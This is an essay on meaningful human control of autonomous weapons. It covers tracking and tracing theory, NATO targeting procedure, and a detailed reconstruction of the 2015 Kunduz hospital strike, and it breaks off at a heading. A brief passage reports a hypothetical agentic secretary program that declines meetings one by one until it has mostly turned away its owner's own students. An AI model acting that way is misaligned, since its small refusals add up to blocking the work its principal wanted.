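# Commander's intent, rules of engagement and humanitarian law as layers of reasons for autonomous weapons

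## The layers of reasons behind a military attack

An autonomous weapon is one that selects and engages targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and much of the discussion has come to focus on "meaningful human control". The campaign group Article 36 promoted this phrase as the principle that humans, not computers, should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. Many states and scholars agreed, but it was much less clear what the principle required of an engineer or a general.

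*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) aims to supply the missing theory of such control. It holds that a system is under meaningful human control only if its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons. A military attack can have many such reasons. If a bomb destroys a bridge, a true explanation may cite the pilot's decision to release it, the general's plan to hold up an enemy column, the orders that permitted attacks on bridges, the law of armed conflict, or the government's aim in fighting the war. These reasons belong to different people and can conflict, so anyone who wants a weapon to respond to human reasons has to specify which reasons it should respond to and when.

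### Tracking and tracing

The theory begins with an account of ordinary human action by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for what they do when their way of deciding responds to reasons and is really their own. An agoraphobic may see someone in the street who needs rescuing and agree that he ought to help, but be unable to leave the house because his phobia stops him from acting on that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to people and machines together. They treat the weapon, its sensors, its operator and the staff behind them as one mechanism through which people act, and ask whether the whole mechanism responds to reasons.

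They call the required response *tracking*, a term from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick thought that a true belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not have held it had it been false, and would still have held it in other circumstances where it was true. For a weapon, the test is whether its behaviour would differ if the reason or the fact were different.

Their example is a target where children may be present. To get the facts right, the system must register children who are there and not report children who are not. If the figures are actually young men carrying explosives, the commander may have good reason to attack, and the system's behaviour should change with the commander's reasons. A system can get the facts right and still fail to respond to these reasons. It might detect the children correctly and attack anyway, because nobody made their presence affect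 the decision to fire.

A weapon's good record does not prove that it tracks the relevant reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow. A weapon that hit only tanks in trials might have the same fault, and counting the hits would not reveal it. The weapon's response must also be selective. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare it to the mercury in a thermometer, which rises with the temperature but does not move when only the humidity changes.

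Probabilistic software can meet these requirements without being perfect, provided someone sets a reasonable threshold for its reliability. Still, in 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought weapons that start attacks on their own in an unstructured environment would not meet them, largely because the machines of the time could not follow the reasoning that the law requires. They left open that later weapons might do so in the right kind of operation.

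*Tracing* requires at least one human involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, or be in a position to, and also to understand that others may justly hold them to account for it. The same person has to meet both requirements. If programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, and the commanders accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon, nobody meets both. Commanders may find it hard to do so. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, listed six matters that a general would have to weigh before deploying an autonomous drone, including whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether the staff could switch it off immediately.

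The definition of tracking requires only that the reasons be human. They may come from legislators and designers as well as operators, and they may even be bad reasons.

### The proximity scale

*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) proposed a *proximity scale*, which orders reasons by how closely they influence a system's behaviour. The paper developed the scale for cars with a self-driving mode. The intention to brake now is a *proximal* reason, the plan to drive home is more *distal*, and traffic law is more distal still. Distal reasons are usually further away in time, and they are more general and complex. A reason's place on the scale depends only on its position relative to the other reasons. For example, someone on Earth who steers a rover on Mars waits around fourteen minutes for the wheels to turn, but her intention to avoid a crater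 is still the most proximal reason in the system.

Distal reasons affect behaviour through proximal ones. A driver's plan to get home affects the car only through particular turns and changes of speed. But the person with the plan need not form all the smaller intentions. A train passenger intends to reach the city and leaves the speed to others. In an autonomous system, software may fill in much of what lies between the plan and the behaviour, so it matters whether the behaviour still reflects the plan.

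The fatal Tesla crash of 2016 shows how a system can fail to track distal reasons. The car, in Autopilot mode, did not recognise a lorry crossing the road. It did respond to the driver's proximal reasons, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also meant to arrive safely, and the car's design did not serve that reason once he had stopped paying attention. It could, for instance, have been designed to slow down and pull over when he ignored its warnings. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a system can track proximal reasons impeccably while failing to track distal ones, and adds that the failure may appear only over many actions. Its example is a secretary program that declines meetings one at a time, each for a good reason, and by the end of the week has mostly turned away its owner's own students. Similarly,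 a series of air strikes could depart from a commander's purpose even if each strike is defensible by itself.

### The bombing of a bridge

This invented example applies the scale to war. An enemy brigade depends on a road bridge for supplies, and local people use it too. At three in the morning, a NATO aircraft drops a guided bomb on the central span.

| Reason | Who holds it | In this case | A change that should make a difference |
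|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to attack | The operator, here the pilot | Release this bomb on this span now | The pilot decides to break off |
| Plan and commander's intent | The task force commander | Keep the brigade short of supplies until the weekend | The commander now needs the bridge for his own advance |
| Rules of engagement | The political and military authorities that issue them | Attack bridges on this road only at night | The authorities forbid attacks on the road during truce talks |
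| Humanitarian law | States, as its makers | Attack only military objectives, and limit the harm to civilians | Refugees start to cross on foot |
| Political aim | Government leaders | Make the invader withdraw | The leaders accept a settlement |

A *commander's intent* is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state. It is meant for situations that the plan no longer fits. The U.S. Air Force expects airmen to act on that intent when they have lost contact with higher decision-makers (*AFDP 3-60, Targeting*). *Rules of engagement* are orders on when, where and against whom forces may use force. In NATO, the North Atlantic Council, where the member governments decide together, approves these rules and the broad sets of targets that commanders may draw on.

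*International humanitarian law* (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, and three of its rules matter most here. Under *distinction*, attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Under *proportionality*, they may not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Under *precautions*, they must do everything feasible to check the target and spare civilians, and must call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) defines "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances, given the information reasonably available.

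The bridge is a dual-use object, meaning that it serves both soldiers and civilians. NATO has its staffs ask first whether such an object is a military objective, and then whether attacking it would be proportionate. But states read the law somewhat differently. Under the NATO text, commanders who are in doubt about a normally civilian object are to presume that it is not contributing to military action. In 2021 the United States recorded a reservation, saying that it saw no such presumption in customary law. (The Pentagon moved its own manual towards the NATO position in 2023.) So "the reasons of states" are less definite than the table suggests. If it were unclear whether the brigade used the bridge, a weapon built to NATO's reading might hold fire where one built to the 2021 American reading would attack.

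The more distal reasons in the table affect the bombing only through other people's decisions. The leaders' aim becomes a directive, the directive becomes a plan, and finally a pilot forms an intention. Humanitarian law influences decisions at several stages. It shapes the rules of engagement, legal advisers apply it when they review the target, and the pilot applies it when she sees headlights on the bridge and turns away.

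An autonomous weapon changes the lowest layer of reasons. Its operator may intend only to activate it over a stretch of river for an hour. That intention is now the most proximal human reason, and it is earlier and vaguer than "hit this span now". Nobody will be there to see the headlights, so either the weapon's design or the limits on its use must replace the pilot's last look. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio would think this can be done. They argue that responsiveness can come from the people in a system or from its design, so the device itself need not understand any reasons. More automation can even mean more control, if it makes the whole system respond better to the reasons that matter.

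### Closeness, rank and authority

How close a reason is to the behaviour, how high its holder stands in the chain of command, and which reason should win when two conflict are separate questions. Reading the table as a ranking, with the pilot at the bottom and the politicians on top, confuses them.

Higher-ranking people often hold the more distal reasons, but not always. NATO classes some targets as "sensitive", which means that planned action against them needs approval at the alliance's strategic level or from a national government. If the bridge is one of these, a minister may decide whether to attack it on a particular night. The minister's reason is then fairly proximal despite its holder's very high rank. The pilot can also act on quite distal reasons, as when she breaks off the attack because of the law.

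Rank alone does not give an order authority either. A pilot must follow a lawful order even if she would rather do something else. But if a general orders her to bomb the bridge while it is full of refugees, and the deaths would plainly be excessive, his order has no authority, because no order overrides the law. Commanders must follow the American targeting manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), except where they judge that exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise. They have no such discretion over humanitarian law, and they may not loosen the rules of engagement on their own authority, even where those rules are stricter than the law. If the law permits an attack on the bridge but the rules forbid it, the attack may not go ahead. Cancelling it breaks no law, because the law allows attacks on military objectives but does not require them.

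The theory itself might lead readers to confuse how close a reason is to an action with how much authority it has. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketch a simple program for a car that responds to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one. In their example, a tired driver tries to drive past an accident, but the car overrides him and pulls over because the legal duty to rescue is more distal than his plan to go home. They offer this as one possible policy and say that others might give drivers more control. It would be a bad policy for war. The government's political aim is at least as far from the bomb as humanitarian law is, so a wish for quick victory could rank equal to or above the protection of civilians. The proximity scale can show where a reason enters, but which reason ought to prevail is a separate, normative question, as Mecacci and Santoni de Sio agree.

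Herman Veluwenkamp, whose argument Baum and colleagues take up, distinguishes considerations that merely move a person from those that count for or against an act whether or not they move anyone. He thinks that control requires tracking the second kind. This seems right for war, where a pilot's anger may move her but a weapon should not respond to it. Veluwenkamp also points out a difficulty: that civilians would die may be a reason for everybody, in which case a weapon's response to it does not show who in particular is responsible. Baum and colleagues reply that the relevant reasons attach to roles, as a duty of confidentiality attaches to someone as a member of an institution. Armies write down roles and duties in great detail, so this reply may work better for them than for most organisations, at least as long as someone is responsible for every check.

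Sometimes the reasons do not settle what to do. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) treats such cases as a problem for both tracking and tracing. Proportionality seems a likely source of them. Two careful commanders could weigh the same delay to the brigade against the same expected deaths and disagree, and it is hard to say what a weapon should then track.

### The targeting cycle

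A military staff takes these decisions over days or weeks. NATO divides the work into six phases, which for the bridge would go roughly like this:

1. *Commander's intent, objectives and targeting guidance.* Political direction reaches the task force commander, who states what he wants to achieve and picks suitable target sets from those the Council has approved. Supply routes are among them.
2. *Target development.* Intelligence staff study the supply network and single out the bridge. A board under the commander or his delegate checks it against his intent, the law and the rules of engagement, and puts it on a target list. The list may carry restrictions, such as an hour or a method of attack. Protected objects go on a separate no-strike list.
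3. *Capabilities analysis.* Specialists match a weapon to the span and make a *collateral damage estimate*, a prediction of the civilian harm.
4. *Commander's decision, force planning and assignment.* The commander approves or cancels the attack and gives the task to a part of his force, here the air component.
5. *Mission planning and force execution.* The air component plans the flight and carries it out, while the headquarters monitors and can redirect aircraft.
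6. *Assessment.* Staff find out whether the span fell, whether the brigade ran short, and whether civilians died.

This is *deliberate* targeting, for targets that the staff know about in advance. *Dynamic* targeting is for targets that turn up or become reachable during current operations, usually within the same 24 hours, and it applies the same checks in less time. If even that is too slow, as in a sudden clash, forces fight without either procedure but are still bound by the law and the rules of engagement. Commanders may delegate to subordinates the power to approve an engagement, meaning the use of force against one particular target, depending on the kind of target, the risk and the expected collateral damage.

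Closer to the attack, air forces use a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. (NATO's version adds "exploit" before the last step.) If the target is a column of tanks, for example, sensors first pick up something that may be a target, and analysts establish what it is and where. Because the column can move, they then keep it under observation, which is what "track" means here, rather than what Nozick meant by it. In the "target" step, the staff choose a weapon, check the restrictions and obtain approval. Someone then fires, and the result is assessed afterwards. An autonomous weapon may carry out much of this sequence alone once a person has switched it on.

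*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes the term "human command" instead of "human control", partly because a hierarchy and a chain of decisions lead up to the deployment of any autonomous weapon. Such a chain does exist, but its decisions go out of date at different rates. Rules of engagement may stand for weeks and a commander's intent for days, while the number of people on a bridge can change from minute to minute. Writers on the subject disagree about whether careful planning in advance is enough or whether a person must decide near the moment of attack. Suppose that refugees step onto the bridge after the commander has approved it as a target, or that he changes his mind while the weapon is in the air. In the theory's terms, something that ought to matter has changed. At which stages, from the first guidance to the impact, must the weapon be able to change its behaviour in response?

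## Where human reasons enter a planned air strike

The bomb in an ordinary air strike responds only to its own position, so any human reasons that shape the attack must come through the people involved. Merel Ekelhof studied targeting by talking to more than fifty practitioners and observing exercises and war games. She described one such strike in *Autonomous weapons*, a post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and developed the argument in a journal article, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019).

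On a cloudy night, in heavy rain, a pilot flies an F-16 to attack a military compound. The aircraft carries JDAMs, bombs that use satellite signals to steer themselves to a set of coordinates. The strike is deliberate targeting, but circumstances can still change after take-off, so the pilot goes through the same six steps, from "find" to "assess", as on a dynamic targeting mission.

### The briefing

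Before the flight the pilot receives a target package, which typically contains six things:

1. a description of the target, with everything the staff know about the compound;
2. its coordinates;
3. a collateral damage estimate, which here puts the risk to civilians as low so long as the attack uses the planned methods for reducing it;
4. a recommendation on which weapons to use, how many, and in what combination;
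5. the aim points, meaning the exact spots that the bombs should hit;
6. the weather forecast.

Most of these items are other people's conclusions, which the pilot can study but has little means of testing. Even so, this pilot is well informed by the standards of the job. On a dynamic mission, the briefing may be only the coordinates of an area to patrol, with targets sent later by radio, and the pilot may attack without knowing what kind of target it is.

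### The six steps

Finding the compound requires only navigation. The pilot flies to the *weapon's envelope*, the area from which the bomb can reach the coordinates already stored in the aircraft's computer. In the fix step, a pilot would normally use the sensors to identify the target. In this weather the pilot typically does not confirm it by eye, and relies on the aircraft's systems, the bomb's guidance and the headquarters, which validated the target before take-off. Tracking involves almost no work because the compound does not move.

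The target step is when someone should consider the law, the rules of engagement, the danger to civilians and the risk to friendly forces. In a planned strike, intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander have already done this, so the pilot only has to load the coordinates and the course, angle and speed at which the bomb should arrive. The chain of command has also decided who may authorise the release. When the risk to civilians and friendly troops is low, it often lets the pilot strike without asking anyone for permission again in flight.

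Once the aircraft is inside the envelope, a computer indicates the best moment and the pilot presses the release switch, which aircrew call "pickling". The bomb then needs no further input from the pilot. The pilot has probably not seen the compound or anything around it, and so can contribute little to the assessment afterwards. Other people will have to use other sources to find out what the bombs did. The pilot has gathered no intelligence about the target and made no legal analysis.

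A pilot in the aircraft makes a planned strike responsive to new orders until the bomb is released, but not to changes at the target that nobody has noticed. If the commander changes his mind while the aircraft is on its way, a radio call to the pilot can stop the strike. Now suppose that a family has taken shelter in the compound since the staff last looked. If a drone operator notices them, headquarters can call the pilot off. If nobody notices them, the pilot releases the bomb as planned, because nothing in the cockpit is different.

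### A decision near the time of attack

According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the philosopher Peter Asaro and the international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell hold that meaningful human control always requires a human operator to take a "near-time decision" to start each individual attack. This rule is attractive because facts go out of date, and because it means a particular person began each attack.

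Ekelhof's strike satisfies the requirement in form, since a pilot starts the attack moments before the bomb falls, but it is less clear that the pilot decides anything. In a statement that Ekelhof quotes, the campaign group Article 36 says that someone who merely presses a fire button when a computer indicates it, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise human control in any substantive sense. The pilot in the clouds comes close to that description. But one can also argue that the pilot releases a particular weapon with predictable effects on a known target, after a briefing that gave good grounds for thinking the attack lawful. An article on the legal website Just Security similarly finds meaningful human control in air combat, even when a fighter pilot has only seconds to fire at an enemy beyond visual range and relies on sensor information alone.

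If pressing the switch is enough to meet Asaro and O'Connell's requirement, the requirement is very weak, because a weapon that required its operator to press a button before each attack would pass. Otherwise, the requirement rules out a routine kind of bombing. They could accept this and say that nobody should bomb a place that no one can currently see. But then what matters is that somebody has up-to-date knowledge of the place, and an analyst watching a drone's video could have that just as well as a pilot could.

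A pilot can still notice that the aircraft's systems have failed, hear a recall, or refuse a plainly unlawful order. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* gives operators of autonomous weapons a similar role in guiding the system, observing it and stopping it if necessary. It also argues that in some ways they have the least control of anyone involved, because they tend to trust what the machine shows them, they get tired or overloaded, and the machine may act faster than they can follow.

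### Roorda's point of no return

In *NATO's Targeting Process*, Roorda (2015) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Asaro and O'Connell. He argues that the law regulates results, and that no rule requires a weapon itself to tell soldiers from civilians or judge proportionality. People must make sure that the attack as a whole complies, and NATO's procedure has them check this in every phase. He concludes that if they follow the procedure properly, and decide well when and how to use the weapon, they can keep control of a system that finds and attacks targets with no operator at the engagement stage.

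The planning leads up to what Roorda calls the central decision, the point after which humans can no longer influence the direct violent effects. In practice, this usually means pulling a trigger or pressing a button. If a crew can reprogram a cruise missile in flight, the point comes some time after launch. For a platform that searches an area for enemy tanks, it comes at launch, before the platform has found a tank or fired at anything.

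Whoever makes this decision needs to know at least five things:

- the situation at the time;
- how the weapon will function and what effects it will have;
- how the situation might change before those effects occur;
- how accurate the intelligence is;
- what the law and the orders require.

Anyone who is not convinced by then that the attack will comply must postpone or cancel it. The commander can reduce the uncertainty in many ways, such as shrinking the area or the time allowed, excluding targets that look like nearby civilian objects, warning people, or setting up a cordon so that the situation cannot change. The weapon only has to be good enough for the circumstances in which the commander means to use it.

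In Ekelhof's strike, the central decision is to release the bomb, and the pilot makes it. Of the five things, the pilot certainly knows the orders and how the bomb works. His knowledge of the situation at the compound comes from a briefing that is some hours old, and he can only trust that the intelligence is accurate. Roorda describes the person at the trigger as the last one to verify that the effects will be acceptable, but this pilot cannot verify that. He could reply that well-founded trust is enough, or that the judgement that mattered was the commander's. Both replies seem reasonable, but both make the central decision less important and the people who acted before it more important.

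Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, object to planning-stage control for a different reason. They call it the Dutch or "wider loop" approach and find it too permissive, because it helps little with dynamic targeting and leaves the weapon without human restraint after deployment, which is especially troubling when civilians are present. Roorda's menu partly addresses this objection, since it includes limiting operations that are likely to lead to dynamic targeting. A cautious commander who used the whole menu would rarely release such a weapon among civilians, but an incautious one could follow the same procedure and decide differently.

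### What a general would have to know

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that the person in control need not be close to the effect in time or space, or be its immediate cause. They also agree that military rules and practices help to make people responsible, because what someone can fairly be blamed for depends partly on their position in a recognised system of duties. But they think Roorda is wrong to assume that present practices will be enough for any future autonomous weapon. A procedure can oblige a commander to understand a weapon without ensuring that he does, and tracing requires that someone is actually able to understand it.

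Dan Saxon's full list shows how much a general would have to assess before sending out an autonomous drone:

1. its range, accuracy and explosive power compared with weapons that people operate, and whether civilians may be in the area;
2. its ability to comply with humanitarian law in that particular place;
3. whether the mission or the likely conditions call for closer human supervision;
4. whether the general or the staff could deactivate it at once if they had to;
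5. how robust its software is, and whether the enemy could tamper with the drone or take it over;
6. how well its operators or monitors, if it has any, have trained in the technology, in operations and in the law.

Saxon expected this to add considerably to an already taxing job. He warned that the military advantage of speed might influence how much human judgement armies regard as necessary. People who depend on computers for their decisions may also come to feel less responsible for the results, so a commander might know that the regulations hold him accountable and still not regard the drone's attacks as his own.

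An experienced commander could get through the list without much trouble for the bombs in Ekelhof's strike. The bombs do not choose anything, so the question about humanitarian law is really about the planners. Nobody can call the bombs back, but they are in the air only briefly. For a drone that recognises its targets with learned software, the second item alone could be too hard for him.

Roorda sees some of this. He says that commanders should know to a reasonable standard how a weapon would respond to different situations, and that this may be harder for a weapon that runs on millions of lines of code than for a simple device. A more sophisticated weapon may therefore face tighter restrictions, because the commander cannot foresee what it will do. So he and his critics disagree less than it first appears. He relies on commanders to notice the gaps in their understanding and make up for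 them with restrictions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders will always notice, since a commander who overrates a weapon has failed to see its limits, and they want training, design and institutions to deal with the problem beforehand.

*Embedded Human Judgment* suggests a fairly modest standard for how well commanders must understand an autonomous weapon. They need not write code, just as they need not know the physics of bullets, but they must thoroughly understand the risks of the particular system, with help from experts. This seems right, but the comparison with bullets may be too reassuring. Armies have had a very long time to learn how bullets miss, while nobody has comparable experience of how a new target-recognition program fails in a town where it has never been tried.

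### Control by the whole organisation

Ekelhof would rather ask how the military organisation ensures control over the critical targeting decisions than whether the pilot has meaningful control, which she thinks may be the wrong question. Different people set the objectives, approve the targets, estimate the damage, choose the weapons, weigh proportionality and impose restrictions. Some of them finish their work before anyone has considered a weapon. The staff approve the compound as a target, for instance, before they settle how to attack it. A debate about one ultimate decision, at the moment of the trigger pull, leaves out most of this work.

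She calls this *distributed control*. She would keep meaningful human control as a threshold for acceptable behaviour, but apply it to the whole targeting cycle. She warned that states might weaken existing law if they wrote new rules based on a mistaken idea of how targeting works.

This description of the strike is hard to fault, but it is not enough as a standard, because control can be spread over many people and still be inadequate. Forty conscientious people can together kill the family in the compound if each assumes that someone else has checked it recently.

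Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give an example from civil aviation. Airliners carry systems that steer them away from a collision, and pilots normally defer to these in an emergency. A pilot therefore has an earlier duty to check, or have others check, whether the working environment will let him do what he ought to do. If he neglects this duty, he may be responsible for a later crash even though he was helpless when it happened. If he did his part and an engineer or inspector did not, the responsibility may lie with them. Designers must not make such checks unduly difficult.

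By the same reasoning, the F-16 pilot may rely on the damage estimate if someone made it competently and the pilot could have asked how old it was. Tracing then holds, because the commander who approved the strike can understand what these bombs do and knows that he will have to answer for them. Tracking mostly holds too, but it is weaker for facts that change after the last observation.

*Embedded Human Judgment* turns Ekelhof's description into a demand that governments specify who exercises judgement, and where and when they do so, during design, command and operation. Distributed control needs a requirement like this because a government could otherwise say that "the organisation" has control when no particular person does.

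### Umbrello's two levels

Umbrello (2021), in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, tries to complete Ekelhof's account with the theory of tracking and tracing. Ekelhof's account supplies the *operational level*, which consists of the plans, briefings and approvals that limit what any soldier or weapon may do. At the *design level*, engineers build the weapon so that it responds to the reasons of the relevant people and so that some of those people understand it. Umbrello argues that neither level is enough alone. Planners who ignore design get a weapon they do not understand and may choose it for the wrong mission, while designers who ignore operations do not know which aims and rules the weapon should respond to. He therefore wants the people who plan operations to sit on the design teams, which would make a commander's intent,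 among other things, a design requirement. He claims that "full" autonomy becomes unproblematic once armies join the two levels.

Umbrello tests the claim on an autonomous weapon that kills a civilian. The civilian must have been inside the area that the planners laid down. If the death falls within the collateral damage that they had lawfully accepted, it traces back to the briefing. If the weapon kills more people than they had accepted, Umbrello calls this technical recalcitrance, and one can examine the weapon's design and use to see whether its makers had made it as responsive as possible to the intentions of the relevant people. If they had not, the weapon was not a proper choice and deploying it was unlawful.

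Part of the problem here is the word "full". Umbrello shows that a weapon inside a military plan does not determine its own purposes. Critics usually mean something more limited by the word, a program that selects a target and starts the attack with no human involved. That is the highest of the five levels of autonomy that Umbrello takes from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The plan sets limits on such a weapon, and the critics worry about what it does within them.

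In Umbrello's example, tracing also helps investigators more than it protects the civilian. It was supposed to guarantee that some people are able and motivated to prevent a bad outcome, as well as help find someone to blame afterwards. Umbrello says his conclusion holds only if armies meet strict conditions at both levels. But then it amounts to little more than the claim that full autonomy is acceptable when people have adequate control, and whether they can have it is what is in dispute.

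He allows that a commander with a kill switch may not understand why the weapon behaves as it does, and so may lack meaningful control. In that case, he suggests, the designers, the military institution or the state might have it. This also seems doubtful, because a designer who understands the software may know nothing about the valley where the weapon is flying, and may consider the attack the army's business.

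Umbrello admits that dynamic engagements are harder, particularly for weapons on the ground, and that the operational level may not be enough there. He thinks replacing the human in the air looks benign because the pilot contributes so little. But he seems wrong to divide the cases into air and ground. The pilot contributed little because the target was a compound that could not move and that the staff had approved at a known position. An aircraft searching a road for lorries has much the same problem as a robot on the ground.

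### A weapon that picks its own target

Instead of bombs, the planners could use a weapon that patrols the valley around the compound for two hours and attacks military vehicles. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) describes attacks of this kind. The planners would not choose the specific time and place at which the weapon applies force. Its sensors would collect data, and its algorithms would compare the data with target profiles that people encoded in advance.

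In the first three of the six steps, the weapon now does the finding, fixing and tracking. In the target step, the legal advisers and the commander have approved "military vehicles in this valley", but nobody has approved this particular vehicle, because nobody knew it would be there. In Roorda's terms, the point of no return has moved earlier, to the launch.

As Roorda explains, NATO practice already distinguishes between approving a specific target that the staff have developed and validated, such as vehicle X at location Y, and approving a set of targets, such as enemy vehicles of a certain type. Attacking any one vehicle in the set requires gathering more information first. People do this in ordinary dynamic targeting, but here they have left it to the autonomous weapon.

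Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out the main rules on attacks, requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to verify its targets. This duty is part of the rule on precautions. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) argues that it concerns the specific person or object that the attack will hit. Mobile rocket launchers may be military objectives as a class, but this does not help if the object in front of the sensor is a lorry.

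Sari divides the duty to verify targets into four parts. Someone must gather information, assess its reliability, decide the target's legal status, and confirm that what is about to be hit is the target they assessed. People can do much of this in advance for a class of targets, but they cannot do the last part until the weapon has found something. Sari therefore concludes that nobody can completely fulfil the duty when the weapon is activated. He reads the ICRC as suggesting that the operator must do so before launch. If the ICRC is right, operators could use such a weapon only where they can vouch beforehand for everything it might attack. On Sari's view, some of the verification remains to be done after launch, and either the machine or a person watching it must do it.

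His analysis also explains why it mattered so little that the F-16 pilot could not see. NATO requires positive identification before an attack, by sight, by electronic systems or by other available means. For a compound, the coordinates nearly provide it, because the bomb goes to the position of the building the staff studied. There is no doubt about which building the staff meant, but the enemy may have moved out in the meantime, so under the British manual that Sari cites, forces should keep reviewing their target lists. Coordinates cannot identify a vehicle that no one has found yet.

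The weapon has to identify the vehicles by a profile instead. The planners wanted to attack vehicles because of what they do for the enemy, but the weapon responds to the features in its profile. An army lorry that villagers have taken over to carry water might still fit that profile. Someone who looked at the lorry before the attack could add knowledge that no planner could have had, which the pilot above the clouds could not do. Asaro and O'Connell therefore have a much stronger argument here than for the compound.

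Roorda's restrictions offer another solution. The commander could confine the weapon to a fenced depot that his staff have watched all day, where every vehicle belongs to the enemy. The staff would then have approved something close to a list of particular targets, leaving the weapon little to choose. In an open valley with civilian traffic, such tight restrictions would make the weapon almost useless, so a commander who wants to use it there must either ensure that a person can check each vehicle or trust the profile.

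## The Kunduz hospital strike, in which all decisions were human

A person who looks at a target before attacking it can still make a mistake. Early on 3 October 2015, the crew of an American gunship watched a hospital belonging to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, northern Afghanistan, for 68 minutes and then destroyed its main building. No software had chosen the target. The fullest account is U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), which US Central Command (CENTCOM) released in redacted form that April.

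### The wrong compound

The Taliban captured Kunduz on 28 September. Two days later, American special forces and Afghan units fought their way back in and occupied the police headquarters. They had expected to stay for 24 hours but remained far longer, fighting off repeated attacks. On the night of 2 October, an Afghan special unit planned to clear a compound about 500 metres away that belonged to the Afghan intelligence service. The Afghans gave its coordinates to the American ground force commander. Neither he nor the controller who spoke to aircraft on his behalf could see the compound.

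The gunship, an AC-130U, took off 69 minutes early because the aircraft before it had run out of ammunition. Over Kunduz, the pilot moved to avoid a threat from the ground, into an orbit where the sensors were less accurate. When the crew entered the coordinates, the camera pointed at an open field. The camera operator searched nearby for something that looked more like a target and found a large compound about 300 metres away, which was the hospital. The navigator asked the controller whether it was the right place, and the controller said yes fifteen seconds later.

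The aircraft moved back over the city, and the operator entered the coordinates again. This time the camera settled on the intelligence compound. He told the crew and asked them to be completely sure of the target before they declared anyone hostile. The navigator acknowledged this, but the pilot did not respond. The navigator then told the controller that the coordinates led to an open field, although they now led to the compound, and asked for a description.

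Relying on what the Afghans told him through an interpreter, the controller described a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate on its north side. The hospital had a covered gate on its north side, while the only vehicle gate the crew could see at the intelligence compound was on the south side. So the description fitted the hospital better than the compound it was meant to describe. One crew member later wrote that the description had made them 100 per cent certain.

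The crew opened fire at 02:08 and fired 211 rounds at the building and the people around it. MSF staff began telephoning officials at 02:19, but the ground commander did not stop the attack until 02:38. In the meantime, a headquarters officer asked the crew whether their fire was affecting the trauma centre "to the south" of their target. The crew replied that all their fire was landing in and around the T-shaped building, which was in fact the trauma centre.

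The American and MSF accounts differ on several points:

- **Deaths.** U.S. Forces-Afghanistan counted 30 dead and 37 wounded. MSF (2015), in an initial review based on debriefings, emails and phone records, also gave at least 30 dead, but MSF later raised the figure to 42, including 14 of its staff. CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* mentions the higher number and adds that nobody has independently verified it.
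- **Duration.** The Americans timed the firing at just over 30 minutes, while MSF's review put it at about an hour.
- **Purpose.** The American investigators concluded that nobody in the aircraft or on the ground knew it was a hospital. MSF's director, Christopher Stokes, said that from inside the hospital the attack seemed to have "a purpose to kill and destroy", though MSF acknowledged that it had no view from the cockpit.
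- **War crime.** CENTCOM accepted that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but said that the label "war crime" is typically for intentional acts. Red River Radio's *Pentagon Report Says Airstrike On Afghan Hospital Wasn't A War Crime* (2016) reported that MSF disagreed.

### The ground commander's purpose

The commander later told the investigators that he had mainly wanted to defend his own troops and the Afghans, and that he meant the aircraft to fire at heavy weapons and strong points. The controller did not pass all of this on. He spoke of lightening the load for the partner forces, and later of "softening the target". The crew asked what that meant, and after half a minute he replied that the intent was to "destroy targets of all opportunity that may impede partner forces' success".

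The aircraft's crew received the commander's intent without its limits. Nobody at the hospital was firing a heavy weapon, so the fuller version would have given the crew a reason to hold fire. Under the version they heard, almost anyone near the convoy's destination could be a target. The camera operator complained that the controller was being vague and that he could not tell whether the order meant people with weapons or just anybody.

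### The rules of engagement

The rules allowed the Americans to defend themselves and certain Afghan units against hostile acts, but firing on a place to prepare for an assault required approval from the commander of the whole international mission. The ground commander cited self-defence as his authority, saying he had heard gunfire and believed the Afghan convoy was pinned down near its objective. The convoy was actually about nine kilometres away, and nobody was shooting at it. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan found his account implausible and concluded that he had wilfully broken the rules.

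The gunship's crew had been following the convoy on an infrared sensor, so they had enough information to see that the stated authority did not fit the facts. The navigator asked which rules applied, and the controller named the self-defence rule, but nobody asked who was under attack. The crew had also seen nine people at the hospital, walking about or sitting, none visibly armed. When the navigator reported nine adult males, the controller immediately answered that the Taliban held the compound and that the nine were therefore hostile. The controller thus made them targets because of where they were, although the rules required a hostile act or evidence that one was coming.

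More training might have helped, but lawyers at every command said they had already provided it. The investigators still found that many commands had trouble explaining their own rules and that the ground commander was unsure which authorities he was operating under that night.

### The no-strike list

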